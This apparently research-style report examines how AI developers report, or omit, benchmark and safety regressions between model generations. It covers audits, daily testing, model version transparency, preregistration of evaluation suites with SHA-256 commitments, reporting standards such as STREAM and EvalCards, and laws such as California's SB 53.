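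Almost half of the new models' safety scores fell, but not all of these 19 falls were meaningful. Six were smaller than the 2.2 points that chance would produce on average, and only seven exceeded 5 points. The two largest were both between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, where scores fell by 26.6 points on truthfulness and 22.0 on a test of social bias.

Drops this large might come partly from the test setup. One of the three prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, but the team cut responses off after 64 tokens and took the last option letter in the text. A model that reasoned at length could have been marked wrong for a letter it mentioned before reaching its answer. The software found a letter in most responses, so the results alone wouldn't reveal this problem.

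The audit has other weaknesses, most of which Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Each test used one fixed sample of 200 items, and four of the five were non-standard versions, so the scores can't be compared with published ones. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the team ran them in a compressed 4-bit form. The team also didn't keep the answers to individual questions, so it couldn't compare each pair of models as precisely as those answers would have allowed.

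Despite these problems, the audit shows that outsiders can rerun old and new models side by side, and that safety-related scores often move in both directions. To turn it into a study of selective reporting, someone would need to check which of these tests each developer reported for each generation.

A smaller comparison of newer models had similar results. *AutoLab* (2026) tested four pairs of successive models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, using the same harness for all of them. Three of the newer models improved, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus on average over three attempts and 0.12 lower on the best of three. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved overall but scored lower than its predecessor on programming graphics chips. Four pairs are far too few to estimate how often newer models regress.

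### Daily testing

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues have run about 100 small tests on 16 models since the summer of 2026 as part of their project, GardenBench. The tests include identifying birds, decoding ciphers and reading transit maps. The whole set costs less than $50 to run, so the team tests most models every day and the more expensive ones less often. They post the results on a public dashboard.

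The results varied enough from day to day to change the rankings. Over two weeks in August, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and each led on some days. With about 100 tests, one extra mistake lowers a score by roughly a point, so the two would often swap places even if neither model changed. In a July trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly two days before OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The change might have caused the dip, but a small drop over one day is weak evidence.

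GardenBench also marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds text that the prompt told it to leave out, which Anthropic's models often did. A lower score could therefore mean that a model has become chattier rather than worse at the task. The project doesn't run the benchmarks in release documents, so it can't fill the gaps in a launch table. But it creates a dated record of each model's scores, which would remain after a developer withdrew the model. A similar archive for widely reported benchmarks would make later audits much easier.

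### Automating the search

A language model could do much of the reading that an audit requires, as one has for clinical trial registries. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the primary outcomes in each trial's registry entry at the start of the study with those in the final version. They found that 11,078 (40.7%) of 27,227 trials of drugs regulated in the US had changed a primary outcome after the trial began.

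The team checked GPT-4o against 100 hand-labelled trials using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed changes and false alarms. The model scored 0.88 for added outcomes, 0.81 for removed ones and only 0.67 for modified ones. Modifications were also the most common type of change, affecting 33.4% of trials, so the overall rate of 40.7% is only approximate.

The study found changes more often in industry-funded trials (47.7%) than in other trials (32.9%), which most of the smaller audits did not. Those audits compared registries with papers, while this study compared versions of the same registry entry. Companies may change their outcomes more often, or they may just update their entries more diligently.

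For AI releases, a language model could extract the benchmarks from two sets of documents and list those missing from the later set. It could start with Baack and colleagues' catalogue of 2025 announcements, but it would also need the model cards and technical reports. A changed harness would probably be harder to detect than a missing benchmark, just as GPT-4o was worse at spotting modified outcomes than removed ones.

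Matching names is another difficulty. If an audit tool were only as accurate as the software that Reuel and colleagues built (77.4%), it could wrongly mark as missing about 29 of the 130 benchmarks reported again in the invented example. A person should therefore check every benchmark the tool marks as missing, which is still much quicker than reading every document.

### Is the model on sale the one that was tested?

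Running the missing tests is harder when a model is available only through its developer's servers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model that customers use. It scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on their public documents, terms of service and programming interfaces.

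| What the developer provides | Developers, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to call one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that leave room for benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the model served is the one tested | 0 |

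Most of these developers publish a lot about safety, and six compare new versions with old ones. But only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, and even then some results in its cards are the highest across several internal snapshots. OpenAI's GPT-5 card refers to "gpt-5-thinking", while customers use dated snapshots such as the one from 7 August 2025, and OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which of these it tested.

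None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one that was evaluated. The interface may return a version name, but customers can't verify it. The developer could also have changed the system prompt or a safety filter without changing the name. If an auditor's score is lower than the published one, the cause could be a different model, system prompt, safety filter or evaluation harness, or chance.

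General model names are even less reliable. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of models over 19 months, with ten documented releases. An auditor who used that name to test an old model would have tested the current one instead.

The older model may also no longer be available. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. That gives auditors a few more months to test it, though a hosting company may use different filters or numerical precision, which can change the scores. One host, Replicate, identifies each model version by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can later check that the version hasn't changed. This suggests major developers could offer something similar.

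Six of the nine companies have terms that might discourage an audit, though only Cohere's mention benchmarking. The other five restrict the use of their models to build or support competing products. Abraham and Bucknall count these restrictions because a company could apply them to benchmarking. An academic auditor is an unlikely target, but Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and the press reported that benchmarking was among its concerns. Although a second person checked the evidence, one person did all the scoring, so borderline judgements such as counting these five companies deserve some caution.

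### When safeguards change the score

Independent testers had a different problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened prompts for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The API refused flagged prompts, and testers could choose to retry them on the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered them automatically, and the coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log.

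How evaluators count refused questions could greatly change a model's score. The testing firm Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have supplied correct answers to about 38% of the questions.

Neither score would be satisfactory for an audit that uses Opus 4.8 as the predecessor. The higher one partly compares Opus 4.8 with itself, which could hide a regression. The lower one would show a very large regression in science, which customers would notice but which would be weak evidence of what Fable 5 knows.

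Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without help. Fable 5 succeeded on 22.8% of these and Opus 4.8 on 15.8%. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the roughly 35% of tasks that Fable 5 refused, so it can't rule out a regression on those.

Auditors who use private benchmarks may also have to choose between exposing the test and leaving a score missing. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test questions under that condition. Its worry was reasonable, since a private test loses much of its value if the questions leak.

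### Why to start with open models

Auditors avoid most of these problems when a model's weights are downloadable. They can record exactly which version they downloaded, keep the predecessor after its developer stops offering it, and run both without hidden filters or automatic substitutes. They can also keep a private benchmark on their own machines.

Cost could still be a problem. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a project that spent $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, or about $500 per combination. At that price, running 40 missing benchmarks on two models each, as in the invented example, would also cost about $40,000, and repeated runs would multiply that cost. Some tests are far more expensive. One evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000. Question-answering tests on small open models would be much cheaper, so a first audit could concentrate on those.

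An audit of open models might not give the right rate of unreported regressions for closed ones. Developers who release their weights know that anyone can run a missing test, which may make them more candid. Some are also small teams with less time for testing, so more of their missing scores may be for tests they never ran. But the audit would produce the first real estimate, and would show whether the method can distinguish selective reporting from the effects of saturated tests and differences between harnesses.

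## Would registering the evaluation suite in advance work?

Registering a release's tests in advance would give auditors the dated plan they now lack. Experience with clinical trials suggests that such plans help much less when nobody checks them.

### What registration did for trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

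Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate. This is the study's best evidence that registration made a difference.

Kaplan and Irvin themselves say the drop doesn't prove that registration works. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Tougher comparisons don't explain the drop, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running the trials. 18 of the 25 later trials first received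 funding before the registry opened in 2000, so most of the later trials had probably begun before they could register there. Registering halfway through a trial can still prevent some outcome switching, but less than registering at the start.

Gopal, Wallach and colleagues compared registered and unregistered trials from the same years in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018). They collected 486 trials from ten leading journals of US medical societies. Among the trials whose results they could classify, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported a favourable primary outcome, against 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). The gap is large, but it rests on only 35 unregistered trials. Unregistered trials were also more often small or not randomised, and such trials tend to report more favourable results regardless of registration.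 Gopal and colleagues also cite a larger study that found only a marginal association between registration and favourable results.

Many researchers registered late. Of the 439 registered trials, 23% were registered more than a month after enrolment began, and 15% were registered so late that the researchers could already have seen some outcomes. In the last group, 42 of the 61 trials with a classifiable result (69%) had favourable results, only slightly more than the 64% among trials registered earlier. Researchers who registered on time were no more likely to stick to their registered primary outcome than those who registered late.

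One likely reason is that few people look at the entries. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed trial authors and reviewers. Of the 676 who had recently reviewed a trial, only 34% had checked the registry.

In *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, Jones, Adams and colleagues tested whether showing reviewers a trial's registered primary outcome makes the published outcome more likely to match it. Thirteen journals began sending reviewers a sheet with this information at different times, in random order. Published outcomes matched a clear entry made in advance in 27 of 68 papers (40%) with the sheet and 40 of 105 (38%) without it. After adjustment, the estimated effect was a 6-point fall in matches, with a 90% confidence interval from a 27-point fall to a 15-point rise. A modest benefit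 is still possible, but giving people the registered plan evidently isn't enough to make them enforce it.

### Registered reports and reviewed registries

Some journals go further and decide whether to publish a paper before its results exist. For a registered report, researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan for review. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can later make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, though they can add unplanned analyses. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

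Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would explain part of the gap, but 96% is still too high for a field that tests uncertain ideas.

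A registered report removes much of the reward for a good result, because the journal agrees to publish before the results are known. Registering an evaluation suite wouldn't change an AI developer's incentives in the same way, because customers and the press would still reward high scores. The nearest equivalent would be an outside evaluator that agrees in advance to publish its scores for the new model, good or bad.

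An ordinary registry may do much less. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite a comparison of unregistered psychology studies with ones that had only a registry entry. About 68% of the results were positive in both groups. Wiseman and Watt suspect that the registries involved too little scrutiny, so they studied a stricter one for parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and ask for revisions to nearly all of them. Nobody can alter or withdraw a plan once testing starts.

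Studies in this registry supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, while unregistered studies in the same journals supported 95 of 204 (47%). Parapsychology is a useful test case because psychic abilities probably don't exist, so most positive results are presumably errors. Even 16% is too high by that standard, since chance should produce about 5%. Watt also co-founded the registry, and 15 of its 53 confirmatory studies had no posted results. Still, the contrast with the ordinary registries is a good reason for someone outside the company to review an AI developer's entry before testing begins.

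### Attempts in machine learning

In 2020 and 2021, workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed and accepted papers before their authors had run the experiments. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed a lighter form of preregistration that needs no reviewers. Using their template, researchers record the question, data, measure of success and baselines before training a model. After tuning the model but before testing it, they add the final method, any changes to their earlier entries, and whether they have already seen the test data.

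The first part needs to include the measure of success, because the choice of measure can greatly change a result. Hofman and colleagues describe an attempt to predict how widely social media posts would spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was almost 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation.

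Six doctoral students tried a preregistration template for predictive modeling, with 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw benefits in it. But when asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected, three described adjusting the model and reusing the same test data, which defeats the purpose of preregistration. Others pointed out that a researcher could register a plan and quietly ignore it. Jessica Hullman, who helped design the template, concedes in the blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that "it's still an honor system".

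*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes Fiorillo v0.5, a fine-tune released in October 2026 that reads reports of clinical trials and judges whether a treatment had a significant effect. Before running the model on the test questions, Li registered four pass criteria on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. For example, the model had to beat Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general-purpose model, and its stated confidence had to be close to how often it was right. It met all four.

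Li also disclosed a regression. Version 0.5 was 92.7% accurate, down from 94.1% for version 0.4, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 points. Li had trained the new version only on articles with permissive licences and had registered a comparison with version 0.4 to measure how that restriction affected accuracy. The paper lists every departure from the plan, including a model that Li failed to train because of a software error.

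The criteria were fairly easy to meet, though. Nobody had trained Gemma for this task, and Li had already seen version 0.4's results on the same test questions when setting the criteria for version 0.5. None of the four criteria covered safety or compared the fine-tune with its base model, so they couldn't reveal the kind of damage fine-tuning often does. Li is also one person with a small model, whereas a large company would have many more results to report and more to lose from a bad one.

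Some reporting checklists now include registration. One by Reuel and colleagues includes an item on whether a benchmark's creators registered its design beforehand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Neither would give readers a complete list of the tests planned for a release.

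### What an entry should contain

A registration has to fix every choice the developer could otherwise make after seeing the scores. It should list each benchmark with its version, harness, effort setting and number of runs, name the exact snapshot of the previous model, and set a separate non-inferiority margin for each safety test. The developer should also promise to publish every result, including the category scores behind any average. An independent body should hold the registration so that the developer can't quietly edit it, and should send back any that are too vague to check.

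The developer should register the evaluation suite, then freeze the model it intends to release, and only then run the tests. If it changes the model after seeing the results and tests it again, it should publish both sets of scores. Otherwise it could register one suite, run it on 27 variants and report only the best result.

The safety tests also have to be large enough for their margins. Suppose the old and new models are equally safe but get different verdicts on 5% of prompts. To give the new model a 90% chance of passing, the test needs about 1,300 prompts with a two-point margin, or about 5,300 with a one-point margin. With only 200 prompts and a two-point margin, the new model would fail about three times out of four despite being equally safe.

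Plans will change, so the registry entry needs a log of the changes. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation choices alter model rankings, had 147 logged amendments. A log that long is useful only if readers can tell which changes matter. This was a problem in *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015), a study of 13,238 completed trials. The odds of a significant result were about 1.5 times as high when the registered primary outcome had changed after the trial ended. But 92% of the trials had such a change, and many of the changes may have been mere rewording. For each change, a developer should therefore record whether it affects the scores and which results they had already seen.

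Here is an invented entry for Heron 3, the successor to Heron 2:

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Filed | 4 May, 10:00 UTC, before any test of the final model |
| Results already seen | Scores of training checkpoints on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, but on no other test below |
| Predecessor | Heron 2, snapshot of 12 January. Heron 1's launch snapshot also takes the safety tests, to catch slow declines |
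| Harness and effort | Public harness, version 4.1. High effort and at most 64,000 tokens per answer, for every model |
| Capability tests | GPQA Diamond (198 questions, 10 runs); SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks, 5 runs); SimpleQA (4,326 questions, 1 run); MRCR with eight items and 256,000 tokens (5 runs) |
| Safety tests | Self-harm (1,500 prompts, margin 2 points); hate and harassment (1,500 prompts, margin 2 points); unjustified refusals (1,500 prompts, margin 3 points) |
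| Dropped since Heron 2 | MMLU, because Heron 2 scored 97%. Both models take it one last time |
| Secret tests | Six, written and held by an outside evaluator. Fingerprint 7c1e…b093. The list becomes public on 4 November |
| Publication | Every score and category score in the system card on launch day. If a second version of the final model takes the tests, both sets of scores |
| Change log | 9 May: harness 4.2 replaces 4.1, which cut off long answers. Affects scores. Heron 2's results seen, Heron 3's not. Both models start again |

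If Heron 3's system card then had no SimpleQA score, readers would know that the developer had broken a promise. They could also use the entry to spot a changed harness, a comparison with a different predecessor, or an average published without its category scores. The developer could still put a bad result where few readers would see it, such as on page 212.

### Keeping part of the list secret

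A developer might want to hide some tests until after the launch, either to keep people from preparing for them or because their names would reveal an unannounced product. A cryptographic commitment lets it fix the list now and reveal it later:

1. The developer writes the list in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a string of 64 characters, often called a fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
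3. It publishes the string in the dated entry.
4. After the launch, it publishes the file. Anyone can run SHA-256 on it and check that the string matches.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the list from its fingerprint. Without it, a list chosen from 40 well-known benchmarks and written in a standard format would be one of 2⁴⁰ possible lists, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer could calculate the fingerprint of each one and find the match.

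*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a test of three leading models. Before generating any data, the researchers put their predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts for each part of the test in a file, and fixed the file's contents with a SHA-256 fingerprint. Any later version gets a new fingerprint, and results obtained with it must flag the change. Their software also checked the model name returned with every answer and stopped if it was wrong.

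A fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed. A developer could publish ten fingerprints for ten different lists and later reveal the one that suited its results, so the registry should accept only one per release. The registry should also flag any developer that misses its deadline for revealing the list. If each test had its own fingerprint and random number, the developer could reveal retired tests and keep the others secret.

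### Objections that a good design can meet

Registration would still work if benchmarks saturated or leaked within months, because each entry covers a single release and the developer can change the list for the next one. To drop a benchmark, it would only have to give its reason and run the benchmark one last time on both models, as in the Heron 3 entry. OpenAI gave reasons when it dropped two faulty monitorability tests, but readers couldn't see how GPT-5.5 had done on them, which a final run would have shown. If a benchmark leaks after registration, the developer can publish the score with a warning beside it.

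Releases also sometimes come within weeks of each other, but filling in an entry takes little time because a developer already needs most of the information to run the tests. Li filed the criteria for Fiorillo v0.5 on 1 October and released the model the next day. Running every test on both models takes longer, though a careful developer would do much of that anyway. An outside reviewer would have trouble keeping up, so software should check that the entry is complete and a person should review what has changed since the last entry.

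A public entry could also reveal a coming launch to competitors. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a dated entry private until a chosen date, as Li did. A company could do the same or publish only a fingerprint of the entry.

### Objections that survive

A harder problem is that developers test their models throughout training, so they may already know most of the results when they register a suite. Suppose a developer tests a late checkpoint on the 20 benchmarks of the earlier example and registers the eight with the largest gains, which average 2.8 points although the model is no better overall. If half of the variance in the changes comes from real strengths and half from noise, new runs of the final model on those eight will still show an average gain of about 1.4 points, because the developer chose benchmarks that favor the model's real strengths. Registration removes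 only the part of the apparent gain that came from noise.

The developer could reduce this problem by registering much earlier, preferably when it releases the predecessor. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that this is practical. The researchers tried their protocol on 14 existing models and registered it on 25 March 2026, along with rules for which future models would count. They then ran it on six models that came out later. They took their confirmatory result from the first eligible one, Grok 4.20, so they couldn't pick a model that suited them. But as outsiders, they had no access to unreleased models. A developer often has its next model well into training when it launches the current one, and may already know where it is weak.

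A developer can also choose a suite because it expects the model to pass. Requiring it to keep every benchmark from the predecessor's release documents, or explain each omission, would limit this but wouldn't help with weaknesses the developer has never reported on. For those, someone else has to choose some of the tests. Suppose an outside body keeps a pool of 40 benchmarks and draws eight at random after the developer has frozen the model. If the model has regressed on ten of the 40, the chance that the draw misses all ten is about 8%. However, a developer that wants to hide a regression is unlikely to volunteer for tests it didn't choose.

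Registering tests in advance also encourages developers to train for them. If engineers know for months that their model will face a certain self-harm test, they may improve its score without making it much safer. Publishing only a fingerprint of the prompt list doesn't solve this, because the company that wrote the list still knows what is on it. The solution is to have an outside evaluator write the prompts, publish only their fingerprint and use new ones for each release. That is feasible for safety tests with a few thousand prompts, but much more expensive for benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, where each task needs a real code base and working tests. Developers already have an incentive to train for popular capability benchmarks, so registration probably wouldn't increase the problem much there.

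Finally, a developer could run the whole suite in private, drop the tests that went badly, and then file an entry falsely stating that it had seen no results. Outsiders couldn't detect this from the registry alone. A false entry would still be riskier than a missing row in a launch table, because a former employee or a leaked test log could prove that the company had lied.

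## Would reporting standards and legal duties work?

A developer that would rather not publish its regressions is unlikely to register its tests voluntarily. Reporting standards and laws instead specify what release documents must contain. They would work only if following them prevented a developer from hiding a regression. As of December 2026, a developer can usually follow the existing standards and laws and still hide one.

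### STREAM

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how its score compares with those of humans or other models, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns 1 point for meeting a criterion in full, 0.5 for meeting a stated minimum and 0 otherwise. Information counts only if it appears in the report itself.

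A higher score on these tests is worse, because it means the new model knows more that could help someone make a weapon. STREAM does not require developers to report the predecessor's score. They must compare the model with human experts, or explain why they can't and offer another reference point. That reference point could be an earlier model, but STREAM warns that comparing models only with each other can hide how dangerous they have all become.

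Two criteria could reveal unreported tests. One requires developers to report the results of any runs under importantly different conditions, such as weaker safeguards, or to state that there were none. The other gives full credit only if the developer describes any important evidence besides the benchmarks it reports. The designers' example answer mentions 12 threat scenarios that the imaginary developer tested but considers too hazardous to describe. But neither criterion requires a full list of tests, and graders score only the evaluations they find in the report, so a developer can drop a benchmark without losing points or giving a reason.

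In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most evaluations independently, resolved disagreements in a group and sent the results to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and saying what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

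Individual evaluations scored much lower than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so others would probably have scored lower. They also predate STREAM, so the scores don't show whether the standard changes what developers publish.

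Google DeepMind's report lacked human baselines but compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models. Readers need that comparison to spot regressions, but STREAM gives no specific credit for it.

A comparison with a predecessor can still mislead. In its o3 report, OpenAI gave scores of 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1 on a test of virology troubleshooting, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The first version may have been too easy to tell the models apart. OpenAI published its report before the makers recommended the harder version, so there is no reason to suspect concealment. STREAM now requires developers to point out and justify departures from a test's recommended method.

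### EvalCards and Audit Cards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter document that summarizes a model's capability and safety scores, giving the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each. Developers would put the card wherever people access the model and update it at each major version, so that users learn of improvements and "potential regressions". EvalCards are unrelated to Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built to bring scattered results together.

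The form can't guarantee that, because it has no column for the previous model and developers choose which benchmarks to include. If a developer left one out, a reader would have to find the previous model's card to notice. Dhar and colleagues deliberately ask for whatever tests a developer has run, without demanding completeness, so that small teams can take part. They also warn of "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or flattering.

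A revised version of the proposal adds a field for outside risk assessments and a procedure for challenging a developer's claims, with a named team and deadlines for replies. The procedure would help someone who has rerun a missing test and found a regression. The revision also includes a sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, which Dhar and colleagues filled in from public documents. It has 11 capability scores and "N.A" in every safety field, so readers still can't tell whether the developer ran no safety tests or kept the results to itself.

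*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card explains the evaluators' reasoning, assumptions and limitations, as well as who they are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The overall average was 0.86, but the average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and only 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

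Staufer and colleagues warn that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if reported selectively. They say an audit card should state when the results will become out of date and whether anyone will repeat the test, which could prompt a developer to test the next model too. But the card's nine points don't include a comparison with an earlier model.

| Standard | Predecessor's score? | Tests run but not reported? | Reasons for dropping a test? |
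|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Not required | Only important evidence and major variations in test conditions | Not required |
| EvalCards | Not on the card, though a new card should follow each major version | Not required | Not required |
| Audit Cards | Not among the nine points | Not among the nine points | Not specifically, though evaluators should justify their methods |

The proposed safety card for open-weight models has a tick-box for comparison with the base model, but developers can tick it without giving scores. CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials, is stricter than any of these standards, yet journals that endorsed it published fewer than half of COMPare's correction letters. A better-worded standard for AI would probably have the same problem unless someone enforced it.

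### What the law requires

The main legal rules cover only the most powerful models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Its final text replaced much of the original with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

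| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | A detailed report on "systemic" risks, meaning severe and large-scale ones | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Broadly as in California |
| Who receives them | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public | The public, with some filings to the state |
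| Updates | Covers changes that undermine the original risk assessment | Covers new and substantially modified models | Broadly as in California |
| False statements | The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to official requests | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers, with an exemption for reasonable statements in good faith | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
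| A fall in an ordinary safety score | Only if it bears on a systemic risk | Not covered | Probably not covered |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If Heron 2 became more likely to encourage self-harm, its developer wouldn't have to report the change. The law also wouldn't have required Google to disclose Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise in text-safety violations, or OpenAI to disclose most of the drops in scores from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Drops in coding or long-document performance are even further outside its scope, and small fine-tunes are far below its computing threshold.

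Even a regression in a catastrophic risk could stay hidden from the public. Suppose Heron 2 gives better help with making a pathogen than Heron 1 did. Its developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments required by its safety framework. In that summary, the developer could truthfully report that Heron 2 is below its danger threshold without mentioning how much closer Heron 2 is to that threshold than Heron 1 was. In Europe, the AI Office would get a more detailed report, but the public might not.

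The ban on false statements is also narrow. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer that calls Heron 2 its "safest model yet" after the model's self-harm score dropped has probably not broken either rule, though general laws on misleading advertising might apply. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The maximum of $1 million would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

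Other parts of SB 53 could help more. A developer that redacts a required document must, where possible, describe what it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years. This would reveal that some results were withheld, but it doesn't apply to tests the developer never included in the document. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation, so one who had seen the internal results could safely report a false summary.

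New York may yet go further. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is unclear whether those powers would extend to requiring comparisons with earlier models.

The US law on posting clinical trial results is much more specific. Sponsors of many trials must post the results for their primary and secondary outcomes, good or bad, on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and overall for 64%. The law allowed fines of more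 than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any by then.

More than a third of results were missing under a clear legal duty that nobody enforced. But the duty was precise enough for outsiders to count the missing results and name the sponsors responsible. Outsiders couldn't do this under SB 53, because the law doesn't say which tests a developer must run or report.

### Commitments that nobody checks

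Large AI developers also make promises about testing in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how openly developers change these promises. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of the frameworks from 12 developers, along with each developer's account of what it had changed, and then followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers.

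Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength, consequences, level of disclosure, or who had to carry it out. For each one, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the revisions came with an account:

| Revision | Material changes | Identified | Only the topic mentioned | Not mentioned |
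|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
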